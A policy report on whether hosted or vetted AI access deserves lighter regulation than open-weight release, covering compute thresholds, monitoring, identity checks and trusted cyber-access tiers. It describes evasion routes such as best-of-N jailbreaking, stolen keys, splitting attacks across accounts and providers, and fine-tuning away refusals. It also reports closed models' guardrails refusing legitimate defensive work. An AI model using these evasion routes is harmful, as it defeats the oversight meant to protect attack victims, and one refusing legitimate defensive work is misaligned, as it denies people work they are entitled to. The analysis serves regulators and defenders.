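# Closed and Tiered Access to AI Models as Grounds for Lighter Regulation

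## Release modes, designations and obligations

Some companies that train large AI models publish them as files that anyone can download and run. Others keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, often only to customers whose identity they have checked, and sometimes offer a stronger or less restricted version to a smaller group. Governments have begun to sort the most capable models into legal classes that carry duties for developers, such as safety testing and incident reporting. Regulators have mostly defined these classes by the amount of computation used in training, which leaves open whether a developer that tightly controls access should get a lighter class, or lighter duties, than the model's training or abilities would otherwise bring.

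In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai moved its model GLM-5.3 from closed to open-weight release in about two weeks. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai did so because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Wider access followed, including through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's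 *GLM-5.3* (2026). Until then GLM-5.3 was in closed deployment, meaning that Z.ai offered it only as a service and kept the weights. Since then it has been an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights, even if other things about the model stay private.

Suppose that a month later Z.ai learns that a gang is using GLM-5.3 to break into hospital networks. If the gang is an API customer, its requests pass through Z.ai's servers, so Z.ai can inspect the traffic, close the account, block similar requests from everybody else, or take the model offline. If the gang downloaded the weights, Z.ai has no traffic to inspect and no account to close. It can publish a safer version, but the gang can ignore it. The gang may also have removed the model's built-in refusals by fine-tuning its copy, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. The *International AI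 Safety Report* (2025) states that once weights are public, nobody can roll back every copy or make sure that every copy receives a safety update. Axios noted that Z.ai itself conceded it would not be able to control how people used or changed the model after publication.

Hosted models are sometimes withdrawn entirely, and not always by the developer's choice. *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (The Context, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and that both went down for every customer. Z.ai soon used this to advertise GLM-5.2, the downloadable predecessor of GLM-5.3, arguing that a few people should not be able to revoke frontier AI at any moment. Regulators find the power to revoke access reassuring, but it worries customers who have built businesses on a model.

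### The range of release modes

Treating release as a range from closed to open goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). It describes six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open, where "fully open" also covers training data and code. The table below adapts this range to questions of regulation, with separate rows for vetted partners and fine-tuning.

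| Release mode | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do later |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | Anything, including shutting it down |
| Vetted partners | Chosen organisations | Watch use, end a partner's access, withdraw the model |
| Public service | Anyone with an account on a website or app | Watch use, block accounts, change filters, withdraw the model |
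| API | Customers' software, and the users of products built on it | The same, though a customer's product now stands between the developer and the end user |
| API with fine-tuning | Customers, who can also alter the model's behaviour at arm's length | The same, and vet or refuse the alterations |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Publish a newer version |

A developer can reverse any move among the first five rows, at least for future use, but Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a closed model can be opened later but not closed again. GLM-5.3 went through most of the range in two weeks. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest.

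As Solaiman noticed, a developer chooses both what to hand over (answers, an interface for software, or the weights) and whom to hand it to, and a single line doesn't show both choices. Developers can restrict even downloads to approved people. Solaiman counted such gating as an obstacle but thought it unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot see them do it. Tiered access gives different groups different capabilities or safeguards on the same model, so one model falls in several rows at once.

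Companies have commercial reasons to sell access through an API, but there is also a safety argument for it, usually called "structured access" after Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane argued that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that they can use. Publishing the weights gives away both, while an API gives access only to the tool. He compared an API to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

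Structured access, as Shevlane defined it, needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. They can be built into the software, such as a filter on outputs, or they can be procedural. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could leave medical text in the training data and turn away customers who want to use the model for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining or rebuilding the model to remove the use controls. Without them, users could bypass the use controls, which is why Shevlane thought it much better to run the model on the developer's servers than on the user's computer. His early example was GPT-3, for which OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, and those it judged case by case.

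Shevlane also explained why a developer cannot get the same result by publishing a model with something left out. Microsoft researchers tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT, releasing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive replies. The model was unusable to people who could not replace the code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full. Shevlane argued that no level of know-how is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

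The standard objection to controlled access is that it concentrates power in the companies that hold the weights. Shevlane agreed but answered that governments or civil society bodies could set the standards for who gets which capabilities. One of the founding texts on controlled access therefore leans towards public rules for access, and a developer who cites it as a reason for fewer rules is adding their own inference.

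### Exposure and marginal risk

Exposure is a central idea in arguments over whether release mode changes risk. It means how many people can use a dangerous capability, with what safeguards, and for how long. For a time in the second half of August, selected firms had supervised access to GLM-5.3's ability to write attacks on software. The capability was much the same from 28 August, but anyone with the hardware could then use it indefinitely, with safeguards that a skilled user could remove.

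Tse and colleagues divide a model's potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources close to the model developer's own. They point out that an open-weight release reaches all four groups at once. A professional team can then remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users only need to download.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it in practice. Its example is Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which needed at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, worth about $200,000, to run even in compressed form. People using a closed model through a chat window, including malicious users, need no such hardware. A popular closed service can therefore expose more people to a capability than a large open model does, at least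 until somebody shrinks the open model or rents out access to it. However, the closed service's provider can still monitor users and cut off their access.

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. If ten free models already write convincing phishing emails, an eleventh adds almost no risk, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. The first model to write working attacks on hospital equipment adds a great deal, even if people can use it only through an API. The *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a procedure for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lays out its six steps: specify the threat, analyse the risk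 that exists without open models, analyse the existing defences, show what the release adds, ask how hard the addition is to defend against, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to apply the procedure to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

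One difficulty is that people disagree about the baseline for judging what releasing a model's weights adds. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 by Z.ai's figures, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who counts those closed models as existing alternatives will say that releasing GLM-5.3's weights added little. But for a criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI would have refused, the alternative was the best model available without safeguards, and compared with that, GLM-5.3 may have added a lot. Closed deployment can lower risk only if safeguards and refusals of service keep the capability from some of the people who want it.

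### What training-compute thresholds measure

Frontier rules mostly decide which models they cover by training compute, not by how widely a model is available. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 such processors a week. A 2023 US executive order set reporting duties at 10^26 operations. The White House has since revoked the order, but several state laws use the same number.

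Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds as an initial filter for identifying models that regulators should look at. Training compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a computing provider can confirm it without learning trade secrets. It also tends to rise with capability. But Heim and Koessler argue that it should not by itself determine which protective measures a developer must take, because it is a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy for risks". Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar doubt when he vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, asking whether rules should depend on the cost and size of a training run or on a system's actual risks.

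Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list ways a developer can make a model more capable without a matching rise in the computation counted toward a threshold: heavy fine-tuning, using an existing model to train another, enlarging a smaller model, and using more computation when the model runs. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation to run a model can reduce the computation needed to train it by a factor of about 100. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code, and found that none imposed duties based on the computation used to run a model.

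GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a model gaining capability without a new base model. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the later stages that refine an already trained model. Z.ai reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on real vulnerabilities, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that these later stages usually took around 1% of the original training compute, and about 14% at most. If GLM-5.3 was typical of that period, its total training compute hardly rose while its score more than doubled. However, Z.ai had scaled up its post-training, so the true share may be a good deal higher.

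Training compute provides almost no information about a model's exposure. Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models will probably attract more users, which loosely links compute to reach. But a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same amount of compute identically, even if one is kept inside a company and the other is on Hugging Face. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a second measure, but nobody knows that number before deployment, which is when regulators want to apply their filter.

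### Designation, obligations and enforcement

Release mode could affect regulation at any of three points, which much of the debate does not distinguish. *Designation* is the legal class in which a regulator places a model. *Obligations* are the duties that follow from that class, such as testing, reporting or audit. *Enforcement* is how closely the authorities check that developers meet those duties, and what they do when developers do not.

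A hosted model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU line and below the American one. A regulator impressed by the developer's access controls could leave such a model out of the regulated class. Or it could keep the model in the class and drop a particular duty, such as testing how easily outsiders can retrain the model to remove its refusals, reasoning that outsiders never get to retrain it. Or it could keep the class and every duty, but audit the developer once a year while auditing others every quarter. Supporters would describe each of these as credit for closed release, but they leave different duties in place if the weights are stolen. If a thief copies the weights of a model that the regulator never designated, the developer may have no duty to tell anyone. If the regulator has only dropped the retraining test, the developer must still report serious incidents.

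Release mode can also make a duty heavier. Developers above the EU threshold must protect the model against theft, which matters most when the weights are secret.

A regulator can also give closed models relatively lighter treatment by regulating open models more strictly and leaving the rules for closed ones unchanged. Tse and colleagues take this approach in their voluntary framework, which would treat an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. This is notable because their group includes a leading open-weight developer. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes a more cautious joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", which also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it.

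Timing matters most for designation. A regulator can classify a model by its training compute before anyone outside the company has used it, and that figure will not fall later. Release mode can change within two weeks, as it did with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues ask developers to repeat the affected safety tests whenever the release mode changes. A regulator that based designation on release mode would similarly need to review the designation at each change, and to do so before the weights were released.

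## What a provider can control when a model runs on its own servers

The case for regulating closed models more lightly depends on what a provider can do while it hosts a model that it could not do after publishing the weights. Suppose a member of the gang that attacks hospitals asks a hosted model to write code that exploits a flaw in remote-login software. The provider applies controls before, during and after the model's answer, and nearly all of them run on its own machines, outside the weights.

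### The path of a request

Unlike someone running downloaded weights, the gang member needs an account and a key to send the request. The key is a secret string that ties each request to the account, so the provider can link the requests to one another and close the account. This helps less when the key belongs to someone else. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which a provider can hardly detect without watching for abnormal traffic.

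Opening an account usually means accepting a usage policy, a contract that lists forbidden uses but blocks nothing by itself. A rate limit caps how many requests the account can send in a given time. It doesn't stop an attack that works with a single request, but it slows attacks that need many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. An attacker who has downloaded a model can send it as many requests as their own hardware can handle.

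The provider can next run the prompt through a classifier, a program that assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells other developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company may run classifiers on both prompts and answers. It may also compare images with known child abuse material, block matches and report them to the authorities. Matching known images is much easier than judging intent, because an attacker and a defender can send the same request about the same security flaw. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. Their guardrails blocked the work as a suspected attack, so the company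 used open-weight models.

If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. This refusal training is the only technical control on the path that is stored in the weights, so it comes with a downloaded model, but people can remove it. The think tank CFG counts thousands of versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI delayed in 2025 for additional safety testing.

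Checking the model's answer can catch misuse that the earlier steps missed, such as when a gang member presents the task as a classroom exercise but the model produces a working attack. A developer that releases its model's weights could publish its classifiers with them, but the gang would run the model without the classifiers.

A provider can also log how its model is used. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Anthropic requires at least 30 days of retention for its "Covered Models", whose abilities it considers a substantial step up in risk. In November 2026 these were Fable and Mythos versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

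Reviewing logs can uncover misuse that no single request reveals. The gang could split its attack into fifty ordinary-looking tasks, such as listing software versions or writing a login script, and spread them over several accounts. A classifier that judges each request separately would find nothing unusual. Anthropic says its classifiers can detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. Its staff cannot read retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. A developer cannot log or review requests to copies of its model that others run from published weights.

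The last step is a warning or a ban. On Bedrock, AWS e-mails questions to the account holder and may suspend access if the customer does not answer or comply. CBS News reports that Anthropic found accounts using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported them, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If these users had been running an open-weight model themselves, Anthropic would have had no accounts to find. The case is good evidence that hosting lets a provider catch some serious misuse, although nobody knows how many accounts Anthropic missed.

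### Usage policies as contracts

Usage policies typically forbid building weapons, breaking into computers, fraud and sexual material involving children. Many also forbid customers to train a competitor on a model's outputs. Such a policy can cover more than a filter because its rules can depend on purpose and permission. For example, a security firm may test a hospital's defences with the hospital's consent but not without it. Providers therefore enforce much of the policy afterwards, using logs and complaints, and the contract lets them close an account without first proving a crime.

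Contracts also give cloud platforms and business customers some responsibility for enforcing usage policies. AWS enforces the developer's policy as well as its own. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, interprets the AWS terms as incorporating the policies of developers such as Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, each of which can change its policy independently (*Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy*). OpenAI makes business customers who opt out of its abuse logs responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

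A contract adds much less when the provider cannot identify the user. A bank that breaks the policy may lose a service it depends on and face a claim for damages, whereas a gang with a throwaway e-mail address loses an account it may be able to replace the same day, and the provider has nobody to sue. The policy still gives the provider a clear right to cut off the account. If the anonymous user comes through another company's product, the provider can also hold that company to its terms. Beyond that, the policy deters only people who have something to lose, which is why the identity checks in the next section matter.

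When a developer publishes a model's weights, its usage policy becomes a licence. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, restricts certain uses and prohibits training competing models. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports doubts about whether copyright covers weights at all. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". If he is right, a licence that relies on copyright may have little force against someone who received the file from a third party and agreed to nothing. Even a valid licence is hard to enforce against users the developer cannot see.

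### What a provider can withdraw, and what it cannot undo

A provider can withdraw access from one user by closing the account. How well this works depends on how well the provider can recognise the same person coming back.

A provider can also remove one capability for all users by tightening a filter or shutting down a feature. OpenAI closed its interface for generating videos on 24 September 2026, though this did not affect videos that customers had already saved. A developer could not shut down a video model in this way once people had downloaded it.

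Withdrawing a whole model is the bluntest measure because it also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong, as the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Providers therefore have strong commercial reasons to avoid it. A developer may also need a reseller's help to withdraw a model. AWS says it copies a developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter, so removing a model from Bedrock requires AWS to act.

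These measures can't take back what a user has already received. If the model explained how the flaw in the login software works, the gang still knows, and it can run any attack code the model wrote without using the model again. The ban also doesn't help patients whose records the gang published before anyone noticed.

Revoking access helps more when the harmful activity needs the model repeatedly. A fraud scheme that needs thousands of fresh messages every week largely stops when the provider revokes access, at least until the fraudsters find another model. If an attack needs only one good answer, a ban after that answer arrives can prevent only later attacks, so stopping the first one depends mostly on checks that run before the answer goes out. Retention periods also limit what a provider can investigate. Anthropic generally deletes unflagged conversations with Covered Models after 30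 days, so if a hospital discovers a break-in six weeks after the attacker used the model, the provider may have no record of the requests behind it.

### Customers who are exempt from data retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier keep their prompts. Providers offer some of them zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or answers after returning the answer. Accounts, usage policies, rate limits, classifiers and trained refusals still apply. Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results for these customers so that it can enforce its policy. But the provider can no longer go back and compare the contents of requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually, while harmful intentions often become clear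 only when several interactions are viewed together.

Anthropic tried to close this gap when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, by requiring 30 days of data retention for Covered Models wherever customers used them. Many business customers objected. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed that temporary exemption in late November. It covers the customers' internal business applications, and some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. Some firms have therefore been able to use a model in this class for several months without the retention that Anthropic judged necessary in June. Real-time classifiers still apply to their traffic,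 and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the prompts, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer holds, and automated systems search related requests for patterns. OpenAI receives only a signal giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Anthropic's system sends the alerts to the customer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the alert queue.

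Sending alerts to the customer works well against a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key, since the customer wants to catch both. It fails if the customer is a front for a gang, because the gang would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic reduces that risk by choosing who is eligible, and it designed the system with more than 100 established companies, including large US banks. OpenAI has a similar problem. It may end a customer's zero-retention exemption for a model when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first. Although an honest firm would want that notice, a dishonest customer could use it to stop its misuse before OpenAI begins retaining its data.

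### Models that customers reach through a cloud company

Many businesses buy access to a model from the cloud company that already runs their other software, in which case the developer may see very little. In early June 2026, AWS described its abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no storage of prompts and no human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 arrived, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. By late November the rule had changed again. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps the conversations for up to 30 days, may review them itself, and shares none of them with the developer.

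The same model therefore comes with different monitoring depending on how the customer reaches it:

| How the customer uses Fable 5 | Who keeps the prompts and answers | Who reviews suspicious ones |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic, normally for 30 days | Automated systems, then approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Through Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Under the temporary exemption | Nobody, though Anthropic may keep flagged content | Real-time classifiers, with no stored history to compare |
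| With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses its own storage | Automated systems, then the customer's staff |

On Google Cloud's own platform, as on Bedrock, the retained data stays with the cloud company. These retention rules cover only the newest models. AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier but still capable model, whatever setting the customer chooses.

A reseller can be as careful as the developer, but misuse is harder to detect when it is spread across several companies. If a gang splits fifty tasks between Anthropic, Bedrock and Google Cloud, each company sees only part of the pattern, and none may see enough to recognise it. AWS says it may share classifier metrics with developers, which would help a little, but metrics contain less information than the conversations they summarise.

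Some resellers also let customers change the checks. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and customers who work with a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program can apply for modified filters, modified abuse monitoring, or both. The criteria may be stricter for some advanced models. Microsoft warned that without human review its detection of abuse "may be less accurate".

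### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

Microsoft and NVIDIA's October 2026 guidance covers these controls from the perspective of an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself. Their claim that openness alone does not determine risk is sound, though limited. A hospital that uses a downloaded model to sort letters on an isolated computer runs less risk than one that lets a hosted model issue commands across its network. Microsoft's Michael Scovetta told Help Net Security that open and closed models can share many underlying risks, and that deployment affects how those risks materialise.

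The paper groups the risks under five headings, from cybersecurity to bias, and divides those into 30 narrower types. It tells organisations to check a model's cryptographic signature before relying on it, because somebody may have altered the file in transit and testing can't prove which file they have. Organisations should then add the safeguards that a hosting provider would otherwise supply: input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. They should also keep watching for new variants and new kinds of misuse.

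That advice is useful to an organisation that wants the safeguards to work, but it offers little protection from a gang that downloads the same model. The paper acknowledges that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Both companies also have an interest in open models. They signed a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit such models, and NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face. The letter, which Microsoft published, makes the fair point that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

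In December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training methods that it built with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, a safety index that compares open and proprietary models now uses the risk categories from the Model Risk Bench paper. Better tests can show that a published model refuses dangerous requests when it is released, but they can't stop people from removing the refusals afterward.

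The usual reply to the claim about openness is that who controls the safeguards depends on how a model is released. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal and firmly supports open weights, accepts this in *Responsibility follows control*. A host such as OpenAI controls the weights, access and updates together. With open weights, the developer controls training, testing and the decision to release; the download site controls its file checks; and the company building a product controls permissions, logging and human approval. Buytaert would give each party duties that match what it controls and hold users responsible for deliberate misuse.

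Buytaert's scheme has the same gap as the Microsoft and NVIDIA advice. When the gang runs the model itself, it is both the product builder and the user, and nobody else on the list can still intervene. Buytaert recognises this for the worst cases, and would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

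## Identity checks and trusted-access programs

Providers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who a customer is, which they need to know to keep banned users from coming back. Stricter checks also cover what the customer wants the model for. Banks have long made such checks to catch money laundering. An AI company may require only an e-mail address from a student who wants help with an essay, but a registration number, its testers' qualifications and a client reference from a security firm that wants working attack code. When a developer says it "verifies its customers", a regulator needs to know which checks it means.

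### What each check establishes

| Check | What a pass shows | What it costs an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Somebody reads messages at that address or number | A minute |
| Payment | Somebody's card or account works, which leaves a trail | The price of a plan, and a barrier for people without a usable card |
| Government identity document | A real person holds the document and resembles its photograph | Privacy, and exclusion for people without an accepted document |
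| Organisation | A registered body exists, and a named person applies for it | Paperwork, and a barrier for people who work alone |
| Stated purpose | The applicant has a plausible reason and perhaps a record of such work | Time spent gathering evidence, some of it confidential |
| Continuing review | Recent use still fits the reason given | Stored conversations, stricter logins, and the risk of losing access by mistake |

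Requiring contact details and payment barely slows a gang that attacks hospitals. The gang can open a new mailbox in minutes, and a working card doesn't show that the user owns it.

Checking government ID does more to keep banned users from returning, and it gives the police a name to start from. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, customers must present the physical document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. Persona, an outside verification company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but keeps no copies. OpenAI sometimes asks ordinary users for government ID as well, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. A gang member with a valid passport will pass, because the check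 doesn't reveal his intentions, but after a ban he needs somebody else's passport and face to come back. Anthropic's check also excludes some honest people, such as a refugee whose only identification is a temporary paper.

A provider checks an organisation by asking for its legal name, address and registration number, and an identity document from the person applying. It does not check anyone else in the organisation. When OpenAI introduced this kind of check for its API in 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it covered "individual organization verification—not individual user verification". A dishonest employee, or a thief with the organisation's API key, can therefore use the model under a verified name.

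Because applicants can lie about their purpose, companies ask for evidence that is hard to fake. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* serves security professionals whose work the company's safeguards would otherwise block. A firm that wants to use Claude for authorised penetration tests can show, for example, a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past twelve months. An in-house team must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements provide good evidence of an applicant's skill and reputation but weaker evidence of what it will do on its next job, and they exclude gifted beginners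 who have no clients yet.

Continuing review is the only check on what customers do after they gain access. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also tie access to how well customers guard their accounts. Anthropic requires organisations in Defense Access, its lowest tier, to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on 15 December 2026. A stolen key therefore stops working within days. Anthropic relies on organisations' own statements that they meet several requirements, such as background checks on staff, but enforces others through software. If a customer exceeds the number of users allowed in one of the higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit.

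OpenAI has gone further with individuals. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members would need a login secret stored on a physical device from 1 September 2026. OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October, apparently a one-month extension. A member with no qualifying key left can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

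### How the main programs choose users

A trusted-access program gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public can't use. The best known, Project Glasswing, began when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The company named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported roughly 40 further organisations, all responsible for building or maintaining critical software.

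On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the selection criterion in general terms, as whether a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements. By then, according to Anthropic, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is evidence that the model helped defenders, but it does not show that vetting kept the model from attackers.

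Anthropic never presented Glasswing as a lasting barrier. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing, with about 200 partners, reached well under one per cent of them. The alternative was to open the model to everyone with strong safeguards, but Anthropic said that it had not yet developed them and that, to its knowledge, no one else had either. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with what it described as its strongest safeguards ever.

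Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself, but anyone can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. The program had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI then added higher levels for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders. In August, it reorganised the program around two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The table shows what each company's tiers now offer.

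| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Review in about two days; no default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Up to 75 users; review target of two weeks, longer when demand is high |
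| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Individuals must be 18 and own a hardware key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

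Each of these tiers keeps some restrictions. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in all three of its tiers, and its biology safeguards still apply to users approved for security work. Biologists apply to a separate life-sciences program. Both the security and life-sciences programs now give access to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current successor to Mythos Preview.

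A provider can divide access to one model finely, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI delayed the model's release after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI meanwhile gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, because the leading models were refusing many of them at high rates. OpenAI now keeps Astra's standard safeguards for the public and most Blue members, and reduces refusals for Red organisations. A Blue member gets reduced refusals only inside a workspace or API organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. After approval, an administrator must still switch on the access for particular users or projects, and the user must then enable it for the request. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, reduced refusals always require Red.

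OpenAI decides who gets access based on identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It says no contract or purchase guarantees approval. Anthropic is more specific about evidence but warns that an applicant who matches a listed description may still be rejected.

Vetted customers can also pass the capability on. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from using their access in products for customers, but lets approved security firms build the models into their products and services through a partner program. Anthropic asks for a separate application for each product or service. It has so far ruled out any that let the firm's customers prompt the model themselves, so those customers receive only finished work, such as a list of flaws.

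Continuing review has a gap that affects some of the customers with the loosest safeguards. Anthropic normally requires everyone in the Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data, but customers who already hold an exemption for Fable or Mythos may use every model in the program internally with zero retention. On Amazon Bedrock, only exempt organisations can currently join, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that Anthropic otherwise requires. Anthropic therefore depends much more on having chosen these customers well at the start.

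### The June 2026 suspension

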